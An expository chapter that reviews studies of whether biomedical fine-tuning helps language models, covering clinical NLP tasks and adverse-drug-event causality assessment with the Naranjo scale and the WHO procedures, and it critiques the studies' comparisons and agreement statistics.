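A language model can do well on MedQA because it has learned medicine or because it has already seen the questions. The standard question sets and their answers are public, so they can end up in training data along with other web text. Researchers call this test-set contamination. Some developers, including Med42's, also deliberately train on the official practice portions. Developers who test each new version of a model on the same few exams and keep the one that scores best end up with a model that suits those exams, even if it has never seen a test question.

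In a matched pair, this mostly helps the medical model, whose extra training often includes exam questions. To find out whether medical training helps more generally, researchers need tasks that neither model has been trained on.

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models*, went looking for such tasks. They used 347 case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 140 from the medical journal *JAMA*. Each describes a patient and offers a list of possible answers. They added the six tasks of CLUE, a set of clinical tests that Dada had put together with another group:

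- **MedNLI** is the statement-checking test from the previous section.
- **ProblemSummary** gives part of a progress note and asks for a list of the patient's current problems.
- **MeQSum** asks the model to reduce a patient's rambling message to one short question.
- **MeDiSumQA** asks for a plain-language answer to a patient's question about a discharge summary.
- **MeDiSumCode** asks for the ICD-10 codes of every diagnosis in a discharge summary. ICD-10 is the international classification of diseases, with over 70,000 codes.
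- **LongHealth** has 400 multiple-choice questions about fictional patient records that average about 5,500 words. In one version of the test, the researchers remove the document that contains the answer and add the option "not available".

The general-purpose models may have been trained on the journal cases, which had been freely available online. Dorfner and colleagues argue that this can't have put the medical models at a disadvantage, because each medical model was built from a general-purpose model and had the same exposure. That is mostly right, but further training can also make a model forget memorised answers, which might partly explain a drop in score on these cases. The discharge summaries are a safer test, because they come from hospital records that researchers can get only under a data use agreement.

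### Level at 70 billion parameters, far apart at 8 billion

The table compares the two OpenBioLLM models with the instruct versions of Llama 3. ROUGE-L measures how closely a text matches a reference text.

| Task | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | OpenBioLLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA cases, % correct | 65.0 | 66.4 | 57.1 | 17.9 |
| NEJM cases, % correct | 74.6 | 74.1 | 64.3 | 30.0 |
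| MedNLI, % correct | 79.4 | 80.9 | 74.1 | 44.9 |
| LongHealth, answer in record, % correct | 81.7 | 80.2 | 68.3 | 37.6 |
| LongHealth, answer removed, % correct | 91.7 | 62.9 | 56.3 | 1.6 |
| ProblemSummary, ROUGE-L | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 10.8 |
| MeQSum, ROUGE-L | 36.6 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 26.2 |
| MeDiSumQA, ROUGE-L | 26.2 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 22.9 |
| MeDiSumCode, exact-code F1 | 19.7 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
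| MeDiSumCode, % of codes that exist | 93.9 | 73.7 | 61.9 | 51.2 |

The percentages imply that the two 70B models each solved 350 of the 487 journal cases, with OpenBioLLM-70B getting two more JAMA cases right and two fewer NEJM cases. The 8B models are 34 percentage points apart on the NEJM cases, and their confidence intervals are far from overlapping.

OpenBioLLM-70B also kept up on MedNLI and on finding answers in long records. It fell behind when it had to write in a particular form or recognise that the answer was missing. Its loss on diagnosis coding is the most surprising, because matching a diagnosis to one of 70,000 codes takes a lot of specialised knowledge, and one would expect medical training to help most there. Exact matches fell by more than half, and about a quarter of the codes it produced don't exist.

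The older medical models had more mixed results. The first Med42 got 56.5% of the NEJM cases right, compared with 43.5% for Llama-2-70B-chat. ClinicalCamel scored higher than the same chat model on the JAMA cases (49.3% against 45.7%) but lower on the NEJM cases (38.9% against 43.5%). Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored higher than both medical models on both sets of cases, although it is about a ninth of their size and had no medical training stage.

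### What the summary scores measure

In their text, Dorfner and colleagues wrote that all the medical models did worse than their general-purpose counterparts on summaries, by every measure. Their own results contradict this. On ProblemSummary, Med42 beat Llama-2-70B-chat on all five measures, with a ROUGE-L of 19.7 against 14.4. JSL-MedMNX, a medical version of Mistral 7B, also beat the general-purpose Mistral on one measure, the overlap in medical terms. The claim does hold for MeQSum, where every medical model with a listed counterpart scored lower. (One of their tables puts Med42 among the Llama 3 models, but they describe it elsewhere as a Llama 2 model.)

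ROUGE-L takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's text and in the reference, and calls its length $L$. If the model wrote $m$ words and the reference has $n$, then

$$P = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

One worked example in the MeQSum prompt has the six-word reference "Can Cogan syndrome cause hearing loss?" A model that writes exactly this scores 100%. If it adds 24 words of helpful explanation, $P$ falls to 0.2 and the score to 33%, even though the output still contains the exact question. The penalty is fair because the prompt tells the model to write only the question, but the lost points come from ignoring an instruction and have little to do with medicine.

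This effect can be large with raw models. In their study of the CLUE tasks, Dada and colleagues report that raw Llama-2-70B scored 3.8 on MeQSum, far below the 15.0 that a program would get by returning the patient's message unchanged. The chat version scored 34.9 in the results from Dorfner and colleagues. Med42, which was trained from the raw version, scored 29.3, about 25 points above the raw version and 6 below the chat version.

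### How much of the 8B gap is damage?

The comparison for OpenBioLLM-8B has the same problem. Jeong and colleagues list its parent as the raw Llama-3-8B, but Dorfner and colleagues compared it with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The 34-point gap on NEJM therefore measures the difference between Meta's instruction training and a small company's, which had medicine mixed in, rather than what OpenBioLLM-8B lost through medical training. Neither study tested the raw Llama-3-8B, so we can't tell from them whether the medical training helped or hurt.

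The scores suggest that much of the trouble lies in giving a usable answer. OpenBioLLM-8B got 17.9% on JAMA's challenges, which usually offer four options, so guessing would get about 25%. Its developers report an average of 72.5% across nine sets of exam questions. Dada and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B show that missing instruction training alone can cause a gap this big. On LongHealth questions whose answers were in the record, the raw model got 0.6% and the instruct version got 45.8%, while guessing would get 20%.

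How testers formatted the prompts may also have mattered. According to its Hugging Face card, OpenBioLLM-8B performs worse unless users follow the exact chat template of Llama 3's instruct version. Dorfner and colleagues applied a template whenever a model's files or card supplied one, which should have met this requirement. However, the ready-made code on the 8B model's page gives the model plain text to continue, whereas the code on the 70B model's page sends a chat message.

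None of this explains the poor results of OpenBioLLM-70B. OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct are a matched pair, so the biomedical model started with instruction training that fine-tuning could damage. The best evidence of such damage therefore comes from the larger model, which showed no apparent problem on the journal cases.

Dorfner and colleagues found BioMistral worse than Mistral-7B-Instruct version 0.2 almost everywhere, but BioMistral had been trained from version 0.1. Dada and colleagues compared it with both versions. On the short tasks, BioMistral averaged 40.6, version 0.1 averaged 40.3, and version 0.2 averaged 46.5. On the long tasks, the averages were 23.8, 23.1 and 38.9, respectively. Nearly all of BioMistral's apparent loss therefore comes from Mistral AI's improvements to its own model between versions. Version 0.2 is still the better choice for a hospital deciding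 between it and BioMistral.

### Prompts and sampling

Three of the older models, Meditron-7B, MedAlpaca-7B and PMC-Llama-7B, produced nothing comprehensible with the original prompt for the journal cases. Dorfner and colleagues moved the patient's story to the end of the prompt, which suited the models' training, and also changed the sampling settings for PMC-Llama. These changes didn't help much. Meditron-7B still got only 4.9% of the NEJM cases right, and PMC-Llama got 2.3%.

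The team ran the journal cases at temperature 0 and the CLUE tasks at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, the probability of choosing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

As $T$ approaches 0, sampling becomes the greedy decoding described in the previous section. At $T = 1$, the model samples each token with the probability it assigns to that token. If a model gives the right letter a probability of 60%, it answers correctly every time at temperature 0 but is wrong 40% of the time at temperature 1. When the answer is a long list of codes, sampling can introduce an error at every token.

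OpenBioLLM's developers recommend temperature 0 to keep the model from rambling, which complicates the comparison because some tasks were run at temperature 1. The 70B model matched its parent at temperature 0 and fell behind only on tasks run at temperature 1, so the setting could explain part of its deficit. It can't explain all of it, because the 70B model also matched its parent on MedNLI at temperature 1, and on LongHealth it lost only 1.5 points when the answer was in the record but 29 when it wasn't. The 8B model failed at both temperatures.

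### Twelve medical models on six tasks

Dada and colleagues ran the CLUE tasks on 25 models, 12 of them medical. Their study is larger than the one by Dorfner and colleagues, but the two aren't independent. They share an author, and most of the CLUE scores for the models they have in common are identical to two decimals. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only score that differs is on questions with the answer removed, which is 56.3% in the study by Dorfner and colleagues and 41.6% in the one by Dada and colleagues. The journal cases are therefore the main addition from Dorfner and colleagues.

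Dada and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt for the three short tasks and one for the discharge-summary tasks. They included none for LongHealth because its records are too long. The table shows how each medical model's average changed from its parent's, in points. The last column gives the percentage of LongHealth questions for which each model correctly chose "not available", with the parent listed first. The Llama 2 models can't process documents as long as those in the long tasks.

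| Medical model | Parent | Short tasks | Long tasks | Answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B (raw) | −7.1 | n/a | n/a |
| Meditron-70B | Llama-2-70B (raw) | −4.6 | n/a | n/a |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 | 3.7 → 7.8 |
| BioMistral-7B-DARE | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | +2.9 | +2.7 | 3.7 → 4.6 |
| Internist.ai 7B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 (raw) | +4.3 | +19.1 | 0.2 → 49.2 |
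| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (see above) | −15.2 | −13.5 | 41.6 → 1.6 |
| Med42-v2-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +2.5 | −1.4 | 41.6 → 28.9 |
| Aloe-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −5.9 | −8.7 | 41.6 → 19.1 |
| Meditron3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −2.8 | −15.0 | 59.5 → 7.3 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | −4.8 | −10.4 | 91.7 → 62.9 |
| Med42-v2-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | −7.6 | −15.1 | 91.7 → 12.6 |
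| Meditron3-70B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | −2.2 | −8.5 | 98.5 → 43.9 |

Nine of the twelve biomedical models have a lower average than their parent on the short tasks, the long tasks or both. The latest version of the paper reports 11 of 12 because it counts any model that scored below its parent on at least one task. The three that improved on both averages all come from Mistral 7B, the weakest of the newer parents. Internist.ai made a huge gain on long tasks, the opposite of OpenBioLLM-8B's loss, because it started from a raw model that could hardly answer at all and its developers gave it both instruction training and medical training.

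Dorfner and colleagues found smaller losses in larger models and suggested that the same amount of medical data changes a large model less. The wider set of pairs doesn't support this. Med42-v2 started from an instruct model at both sizes, but the 70B version lost heavily, while the 8B version gained on short tasks and lost little on long ones. Meditron3 showed the opposite pattern on long tasks. The large difference between the two OpenBioLLM sizes is probably due largely to their different kinds of parent model.

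Med42-v2-70B is also the clearest case of a model improving on exams but getting worse on practical tasks. Its developers reported that it scored 1.8 points higher than its parent model on seven mostly exam-style tests. On the long clinical tasks, it scored 15 points lower than its parent.

All seven medical models built on Llama 3 or 3.1 were worse than their parent models at recognising that a record didn't contain the answer (last column of the table). For structured reasoning, this is the most worrying result in either study. Most of the models could still find answers that were in the record. Med42-v2-70B found 79.1% of them, against its parent's 81.7%, but it correctly identified a missing answer only 12.6% of the time, less often than if it had picked among the six options at random. Med42-v2-8B was better than its parent at finding answers but worse at identifying when there were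 none. Formatting can't explain the drop, because both versions of the test required the same form of answer. Exam questions always have a right answer among the options, so training on hundreds of thousands of them may teach a model to pick an answer even when none is correct.

The "not available" option appears only when it is correct. A model that chose it whenever it appeared would score 100%, so the test can't show whether the general-purpose models choose it too readily. A good test for form-filling would include both questions where "not available" is correct and questions where it is offered but wrong.

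### Codes that count upwards

Dada and colleagues list instruction following among the abilities that declined, though none of their six tasks scores it separately. The decline is easiest to see in the coding task, where the models were instructed to return only the ICD-10 codes found in the discharge summary. For one patient, Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned four codes, while Med42-v2-8B wrote S02.0 through S02.9 in order, then repeated those ten codes three more times.

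OpenBioLLM-8B began its answer with F32, F10 and R45, then counted up from R4585 to R4632. The worked example in the prompt has the answer "F321, F1010, R45851", so the model seems to have started with shortened versions of those codes and kept counting. Its exact-code score was 0.8, about what Dada and colleagues got by drawing codes at random from the dataset.

The original general-purpose models had the same problem, but less severely. In another of the printed outputs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lists consecutive codes from Z79.01 to Z79.10. Medical training seems to have made the problem worse. Dada and colleagues measured the share of generated codes that exist, and it fell for all seven medical models built on Llama 3 or 3.1. Meditron3-8B had the largest drop, from 71.1% to 21.9%.

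MeDiSumQA deserves less weight than the coding task. Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated its questions and reference answers, and a medical expert then selected the good ones. Because ROUGE scores answers by how closely their wording matches the reference, an unmodified Llama 3 may have an advantage over a modified version that writes in a different style.

### Why ClinicBench favoured the medical models

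In *Large Language Models in the Clinic*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion about medical models. They built ClinicBench, a collection of 17 datasets, and tested 22 models on it. They reported that, among open models, the medical ones consistently beat the general-purpose ones on all six reasoning datasets and at every size.

Some of their pairs fit this description. ClinicalCamel outscored Llama-2-70B on all six benchmarks, by 14.4 points on the medical part of MMLU but by only 0.6 on MedQA, which is about eight questions out of 1,273. Other pairs don't fit, including BioMistral, which scored lower than Mistral on four of the six. MedAlpaca-7B, one of the three examples that Liu and colleagues give, scored lower than Llama-2-7B on PubMedQA, and it was built from the original Llama, not Llama-2. Llama-3-70B, the newest general-purpose model in the study,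 outscored every medical model on all six.

The disagreement with Dada and colleagues is smaller than it looks because the two teams mostly measured different things. Five of the six reasoning datasets consist of questions with fixed answers, and four of those are public exam sets used to train many medical models. In the sixth, the model must list suitable drugs for a patient. ClinicalCamel also outscored Llama 2 there, 8.4 to 5.5 out of 100, but both scores are very poor.

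The general-purpose models that the medical models were built from were also easier to beat. Most of the medical models in ClinicBench come from Llama 1 or Llama 2, which left more room for medical training to help than Llama 3 did. Liu and colleagues don't label their Llama 2 models as chat versions, and the sample they print from Llama-2-7B turns into nonsense about fractured skulls, as the output of a model without instruction training might. Some of the gain may therefore come from instruction training, as it probably did for ClinicalCamel in the tests by Jeong and colleagues.

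On writing tasks, the ClinicBench results look more like the other results. Liu and colleagues warn that medical training may weaken a model's ability to summarise. They also asked three experts to compare each model's hospital summaries and patient instructions with GPT-4's, without knowing which model wrote which. The experts rated BioMistral's hospital summaries at least as factual as GPT-4's in 68% of cases, compared with 59% for Mistral's. They rated BioMistral's summaries at least as complete as GPT-4's in 47% of cases, compared with 58% for Mistral's.

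The medical models' better factual ratings are compatible with the finding that they invent answers more often. A summary that leaves things out has fewer chances to be wrong, and the experts weren't asking about facts missing from the record. For a form with nine criteria, completeness matters at least as much as factual accuracy, because every omission leaves a criterion unanswered.

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids the problem of mismatched base models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on 30,000 examples of each kind of medical text and compared the results with the original model. Training on exam questions raised the average score on reasoning tasks from 41.2 to 42.1, but lowered the score for generated text from 10.5 to 9.5 and the completeness rating from 51% to 42%. Training on entries on diseases, symptoms and medications from a knowledge base of Britain's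 National Health Service raised all three, to 42.4, 10.8 and 53%. Training on 120,000 examples covering all four kinds of text (the other two were dialogues and articles) raised them further, to 44.0, 11.8 and 56%. The differences are small and the base model is weak, but the results suggest that the loss in writing ability depends on what the medical training consists of, and that exam questions are a poor choice for a model that will have to write.

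## Judging whether a drug caused an adverse event

Drug trials rarely enrol more than a few thousand people, so rare harms are often discovered only once a medicine is on sale. Pharmacovigilance is the work of finding those harms. Patients, doctors and companies report suspected reactions, and regulators collect the reports in databases such as FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's database for drugs, and VAERS, the US database for vaccines. Each entry, called an individual case safety report, describes one patient. FAERS received more than two million of these reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026).

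An adverse event report shows only that a patient took a drug and then fell ill. Causality assessment means judging how likely it is that the drug caused the illness in that patient. The patient may already have been ill or taking other drugs, and the report may omit dates. Assessors therefore follow a structured reasoning process in which they answer a fixed set of questions, give a reason for each answer, and assign the case to one of a few causality categories. For many of the questions, the correct answer is usually "unknown".

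### Ten questions and a total

The best-known method is the Naranjo scale, which C. A. Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. "Unknown" always scores 0.

| | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do conclusive earlier reports link this drug to this event? | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
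| 4 | Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5 | Could another cause explain the event on its own? | −1 | +2 |
| 6 | Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | Did tests find the drug at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 |
| 8 | Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9 | Had the patient reacted like this before to the same or a similar drug? | +1 | 0 |
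| 10 | Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

The assessor adds up the points and rates the link as definite for a total of 9 or more, probable for 5 to 8, possible for 1 to 4, and doubtful for 0 or less.

In an invented report, a man starts isoniazid for tuberculosis, and three weeks later his skin turns yellow. Blood tests show liver injury. He stops the drug, and his liver recovers within a month. Liver injury from isoniazid is well documented (+1), it appeared after he took the drug (+2), it improved when he stopped (+1), and blood tests confirmed it (+1). He had never taken isoniazid before and didn't take it again, his dose never changed, and nobody gave him a placebo or measured the drug in his blood, so Questions 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 score 0.

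The rating now depends on Question 5. If the report also includes a positive test for hepatitis A, which could explain the injury on its own, the total is $1 + 2 + 1 - 1 + 1 = 4$ and the link is possible. If his doctors instead ruled out viral hepatitis, alcohol and other drugs, and the other answers stay the same, the total is $1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 7$ and the link is probable.

If the report doesn't mention any such tests, the right answer is "unknown" and the total is 5, just enough for "probable". In a less detailed report where the other questions total 3 points, answering "no" instead of "unknown" moves the link from possible to probable. So a model that treats missing information as a "no" will overstate how likely it is that the drug caused the event.

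### Two procedures with the WHO's name on them

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) have a system, known as WHO-UMC, for judging whether a drug caused an adverse event. The assessor compares the case with descriptions of six classes instead of adding up points. The classes are certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional and unassessable. "Certain" requires, among other things, that the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again.

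The WHO also has a separate procedure for vaccines. An assessor first checks that the vaccination came before the event and that there is a valid diagnosis, then follows a flowchart. Abate, Poncato and colleagues (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports*, wrote it into their prompt roughly like this:

1. Is there strong evidence of another cause? If so, stop: the event is inconsistent with a causal link to the vaccine.
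2. Is there a known link, through the vaccine itself, a quality defect, a mistake in giving it, or anxiety about the injection? If so, did the event fall within a plausible time window? If it did, stop: the event is consistent with a causal link.
3. Is there published evidence against a link? If so, stop: inconsistent.
4. Otherwise, weigh what remains and choose between consistent, inconsistent, indeterminate and unclassifiable.

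A wrong answer on the Naranjo scale shifts the total by up to three points, and other answers may cancel it out. In the flowchart, a wrong answer sends the case down a different branch, so a model that wrongly finds strong evidence of another cause at the first step never reaches the question about timing.

### Three small biomedical models

*Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether biomedical models could judge if a drug caused an adverse event. It used 150 reports. Of these, 140 came from FAERS and covered drugs ranging from common painkillers to gene therapies. The other 10 were VAERS reports of heart inflammation after a Covid-19 vaccine. A pharmacist and a senior doctor at the drug company Novo Nordisk supplied the reference answers.

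The team picked the three biomedical models with the highest average scores on a public leaderboard of general tests, including one for following instructions. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters. Medicine-LLaMA-3-8B, a version of Llama 3 further trained on biomedical text, and MedLLaMA v20 have 8 billion each. The team asked the models either to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) or to answer each question separately before combining the answers (decomposition prompting). They ran five combinations of model, prompt and procedure. The last column gives the share of responses without procedural errors, as a range across the questions.

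| Model | Prompt | Procedure | Same final class as experts | Reported AC1 | Error-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Chain-of-thought | Naranjo | 56.7% | 0.574 | 40–70% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Decomposition | Naranjo | 52.7% | 0.547 | 52–65% |
| Medicine-LLaMA-3-8B | Chain-of-thought | Naranjo | 63.3% | 0.644 | 72–74% |
| Medicine-LLaMA-3-8B | Chain-of-thought | WHO | 23.3% | 0.297 | 60–71% |
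| MedLLaMA v20 | Decomposition | WHO | 24.7% | 0.327 | 2–4% |

(One heading in the paper attributes the agreement figures in the last row to Medicine-LLaMA-3-8B. The comparison and error sections name MedLLaMA v20, and only that reading gives all three models a place among the five combinations.)

The same model with the same style of prompt fell from 63.3% to 23.3% when the procedure changed. Heckmann and colleagues conclude that models perform better on separate, scorable questions than on a procedure that depends on weighing a narrative. That may be right, but the test was strange. They call the second procedure WHO-UMC and describe the vaccine flowchart, although 140 of the 150 reports were about drugs. They then report most cases as "possible", a class that belongs to the six-class drug system and doesn't exist in the flowchart, so it is hard to tell which classes the models and the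 experts were choosing from.

Under Naranjo, agreement with the experts varied widely by question. The best combination matched them more than 80% of the time on Questions 3, 4 and 6 to 9, which ask about stopping the drug, restarting it, placebos, toxic concentrations, doses and earlier reactions. It matched them about 53% to 64% of the time on Questions 2, 5 and 10, which ask about timing, alternative causes and objective evidence. It did worst on Question 1, which asks whether the reaction was already known. TinyLlama showed a similar pattern with both prompts. The team considers the poor results on Question 1 understandable because the official product information that lists known reactions may not have been in the training data.

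The prompts may have caused some of the problems. Under the chain-of-thought version of Question 5, a model that finds no other cause should note this as support for causality. As the isoniazid case shows, an expert who finds no other cause in a report with little information should often answer "unknown". The printed templates also give the score cutoffs for the four classes but not the points for each answer, so the model apparently had to recall the points. When information was missing, the experts often gave guarded answers, while the models tended to give firm ones.

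An assessor also judged whether the model and the experts had relied on the same clinical evidence. For the best combination, their reasoning agreed in 73% to 92% of cases on Questions 3, 4 and 6 to 9. Under the WHO procedure, the same model's reasoning agreed with the experts' in around 40% of cases on most questions, and MedLLaMA v20's agreed in 1% to 3%. MedLLaMA v20 gave no justification in about 147 of the 150 cases, so its 24.7% agreement on the final class comes almost entirely from classifications it did not justify.

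The other models failed in different ways. TinyLlama mostly showed instruction drift, where it began the task and then stopped following the prompt. Medicine-LLaMA-3-8B sometimes copied parts of the question back as its answer or left out the justification. Another common failure under the WHO procedure was looping self-dialogue, in which the model kept generating both sides of a conversation. These errors don't come from a lack of medical knowledge, but they matter in practice because a safety officer who has to sign off on a verdict can't check one that comes without reasons.

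Even the best combination got the exact Naranjo total right in only 36 of 150 cases. If those 36 were among the 95 cases that ended in the right class, then 55 of the 114 cases with a wrong or missing total, nearly half, didn't end in the right class. This contradicts the team's reassurance that its totals were usually off by just a point or two and that this almost never changed the class.

### What 63.3% agreement is worth

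Two assessors who both say "possible" most of the time will agree often, even if neither has read the report carefully. Statisticians try to correct for this by estimating the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce and removing it from the observed agreement $p_a$:

$$\frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A result of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The common versions differ in how they estimate chance. For Cohen's kappa ($\kappa$), if one assessor puts a share $p_k$ of the cases in class $k$ and the other puts a share $q_k$ there, then

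$$p_e = \sum_k p_k q_k.$$

Gwet's AC1, which Heckmann's team used, instead takes the average share $\pi_k = (p_k + q_k)/2$ and, with $K$ classes, sets

$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1 - \pi_k).$$

Kappa and AC1 can differ greatly when one class dominates. Suppose an expert and a model each call 90 of 100 cases possible and 10 doubtful, and they agree on 81 of the possible cases and 1 of the doubtful ones. Their agreement is 82%. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so $\kappa$ is 0. With Naranjo's four classes, AC1's estimate is $(0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06$, which gives an AC1 of 0.81. Gwet designed AC1 because kappa can be misleadingly low when two careful assessors agree on a set of cases that mostly fall into one class, but a high AC1 doesn't show that a model can tell one case from another.

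The AC1 values in the table also look wrong. Removing chance agreement can't increase the score, so AC1 should never be higher than plain agreement, yet all five values are higher than the percentages beside them. The highest, 0.644, is 96 divided by 149, and the model could assess 149 reports. For Medicine-LLaMA-3-8B under the WHO procedure, the paper gives 0.297 as both AC1 and accuracy. The values are most likely plain agreement figures calculated on slightly different counts. A weighted version of AC1 that gives part credit for a neighbouring class could also exceed plain agreement, but the paper doesn't mention one. For 63.3% agreement over four classes, a true AC1 must lie between 0.51 and 0.63.

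A simpler check is to compare the best biomedical model with a program that ignores the report and always answers "possible". The paper says that most reports (96) fell in that class for the best combination, but not whether this counts the experts' verdicts, the model's, or only the cases where they agreed. If the experts called 96 reports possible, the program would get 96 of 150 right (64.0%), one more than the best biomedical model. If the model and the experts agreed on 96, the program would do at least as well, because the experts must have used the class at least 96 times. If 96 counts only the model's verdicts, the program's score is unknown. The best model's sensitivity, which measures how well it recognised each class, was also low, as one would expect if it rarely recognised any class but the most common.

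It isn't surprising that one class dominates, given what FAERS reports contain. A later study from the same group, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, had experts score 723 other FAERS reports. The team then measured how much the experts' answers to each question varied, using Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s),$$

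where $p(s)$ is the share of reports that received score $s$. Entropy is 0 bits if every report gets the same score. It was 0 for Questions 6 to 9. It was 0.08 for Question 2, because reports so rarely include treatment dates that the experts answered "unknown" 99% of the time. Only Question 5, at 0.75 bits, and Question 10, at 0.45, varied much from case to case.

A report that scores 0 on Questions 2, 4 and 6 to 9 can reach at most 5 points, and only if every other answer points to the drug as the cause. Nearly every report must therefore be rated possible or doubtful. A model can also match the experts on placebos and toxic concentrations by recognizing that the report doesn't mention them. This is a useful ability, but high agreement on such easy questions is weak evidence of clinical reasoning.

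### The claim that biomedical models did better

Heckmann and colleagues tested three biomedical models but no general-purpose ones, not even the models theirs were derived from. They still conclude that biomedical models outperform general-purpose ones at this task, and they call biomedical training a "meaningful and necessary step". They base this on comparing the 64% agreement of their best combination with the 34% that Abate's team had reported for GPT-3.5.

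The two figures measure different things. Abate and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 150 VAERS reports of heart inflammation after a Covid-19 vaccine and asked them to apply the vaccine flowchart. The 34% is GPT-3.5's score on what they call adherence, the share of cases (51 of 150) in which it took the questions in the right order and answered each as the expert had. Gemini did so in 10 cases. Adherence is far more demanding than agreement with the expert on the final class, because a model can reach the same class by the wrong route.

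The closest equivalent in the biomedical study is the exact Naranjo total, which the best combination got right in 24% of cases. This measure is more lenient because different answers can add up to the same total, but harsher because Naranjo has ten questions and most of the vaccine cases needed only three. Under the WHO procedure, which both teams say they used, the biomedical models reached the right final class in 23.3% and 24.7% of cases, below GPT-3.5's 34% on the stricter measure.

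This doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 was the better model. All of its cases involved the same kind of event after the same kind of vaccine. The link between them was well documented by then, and a panel of specialists had confirmed the diagnoses. The biomedical models had to assess dozens of drugs and reactions using a flowchart meant for vaccines. The 10 vaccine reports in the newer study came from the set that Abate's team had used. Comparing the models on those reports would at least have tested them on the same cases, although 10 are too few for a firm conclusion.

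In the older study, general-purpose models also had trouble with the structure of the task. GPT-3.5 agreed with the expert 71% of the time on a typical question and Gemini 53%, so GPT-3.5 got many individual answers right but often made a mistake somewhere in the sequence. In 65 cases, Gemini correctly completed the medical step by placing the event within the plausible time window, but then chose a class other than "consistent", which the rules required at that point. Both models did better on short reports. The median description had 225 characters in the cases where GPT-3.5 followed the whole procedure correctly and 361 in the others.

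Strangely, a paper with some of the same authors cites the biomedical study for the opposite conclusion. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on designing drug studies, states that general-purpose models had also outperformed biomedical ones in Heckmann's work on pharmacovigilance. Nicole Sonne Heckmann is joint first author of one paper and first author of the other, and Maurizio Sessa of the University of Copenhagen is the last author of both.

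Zhang and colleagues cite the preprint, posted on medRxiv in February 2026. The journal version, published three months later, contains only biomedical models. Unless the preprint included a direct comparison that the team later dropped, the experiment can't support either conclusion. It supports only the narrower conclusion that three small biomedical models, used as released, applied these procedures poorly and often failed to justify their answers. Without results for the base models, the study doesn't show whether biomedical training helped or hurt.

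### General-purpose models in 2026

GPT-3.5 was already an old model when Abate's team published, and three studies from the second half of 2026 use much newer ones. The first, the study that measured entropy, tested only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and mainly examined temperature, the randomness setting.

With the temperature at 0, GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts more often than Medicine-LLaMA-3-8B had on every question the team compared, though the two models were tested on different reports. On alternative causes, for example, GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts in 74.1% of cases and the biomedical model in 52.7%. Heckmann and colleagues suggest that progress in general-purpose models has largely closed the gap that biomedical training was meant to address. But on the final class, which they checked on 100 of the reports, GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts 45.0% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the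 biomedical model.

A model can do better on each question but worse overall if it makes a few errors that carry heavy weights. When a report gave no treatment dates, the experts scored Question 2 as unknown, but GPT-5.2 often treated the event as having followed the drug and gave 2 points. This can raise a total from 3 to 5, which changes the rating from possible to probable. GPT-5.2 rated 31 of the 100 reports probable, while the experts rated none of them probable. Across the full set, the correlation between its totals and the experts' was only 0.08.

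The other large disagreement, on Question 10, was in the opposite direction. In 247 reports, the experts found objective evidence where GPT-5.2 did not. The team describes the model as reluctant to assume that such evidence had been obtained. A reader with only the report might well be reluctant too. Some apparent failures of clinical judgment may therefore occur because the model hasn't learned the experts' own conventions, which more medical training wouldn't teach.

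The team then searched for better temperatures with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next temperature to try. No temperature was better overall, but the search raised agreement on the final class from 45.0% to 72.0%. A drug company couldn't expect this result on new reports, because the score that guided the search measured how closely GPT-5.2 matched the experts on the same cases. The method therefore needs the experts' answers in advance. The search reached only 64.0% with a different guiding score and 61.0% with a different search method.

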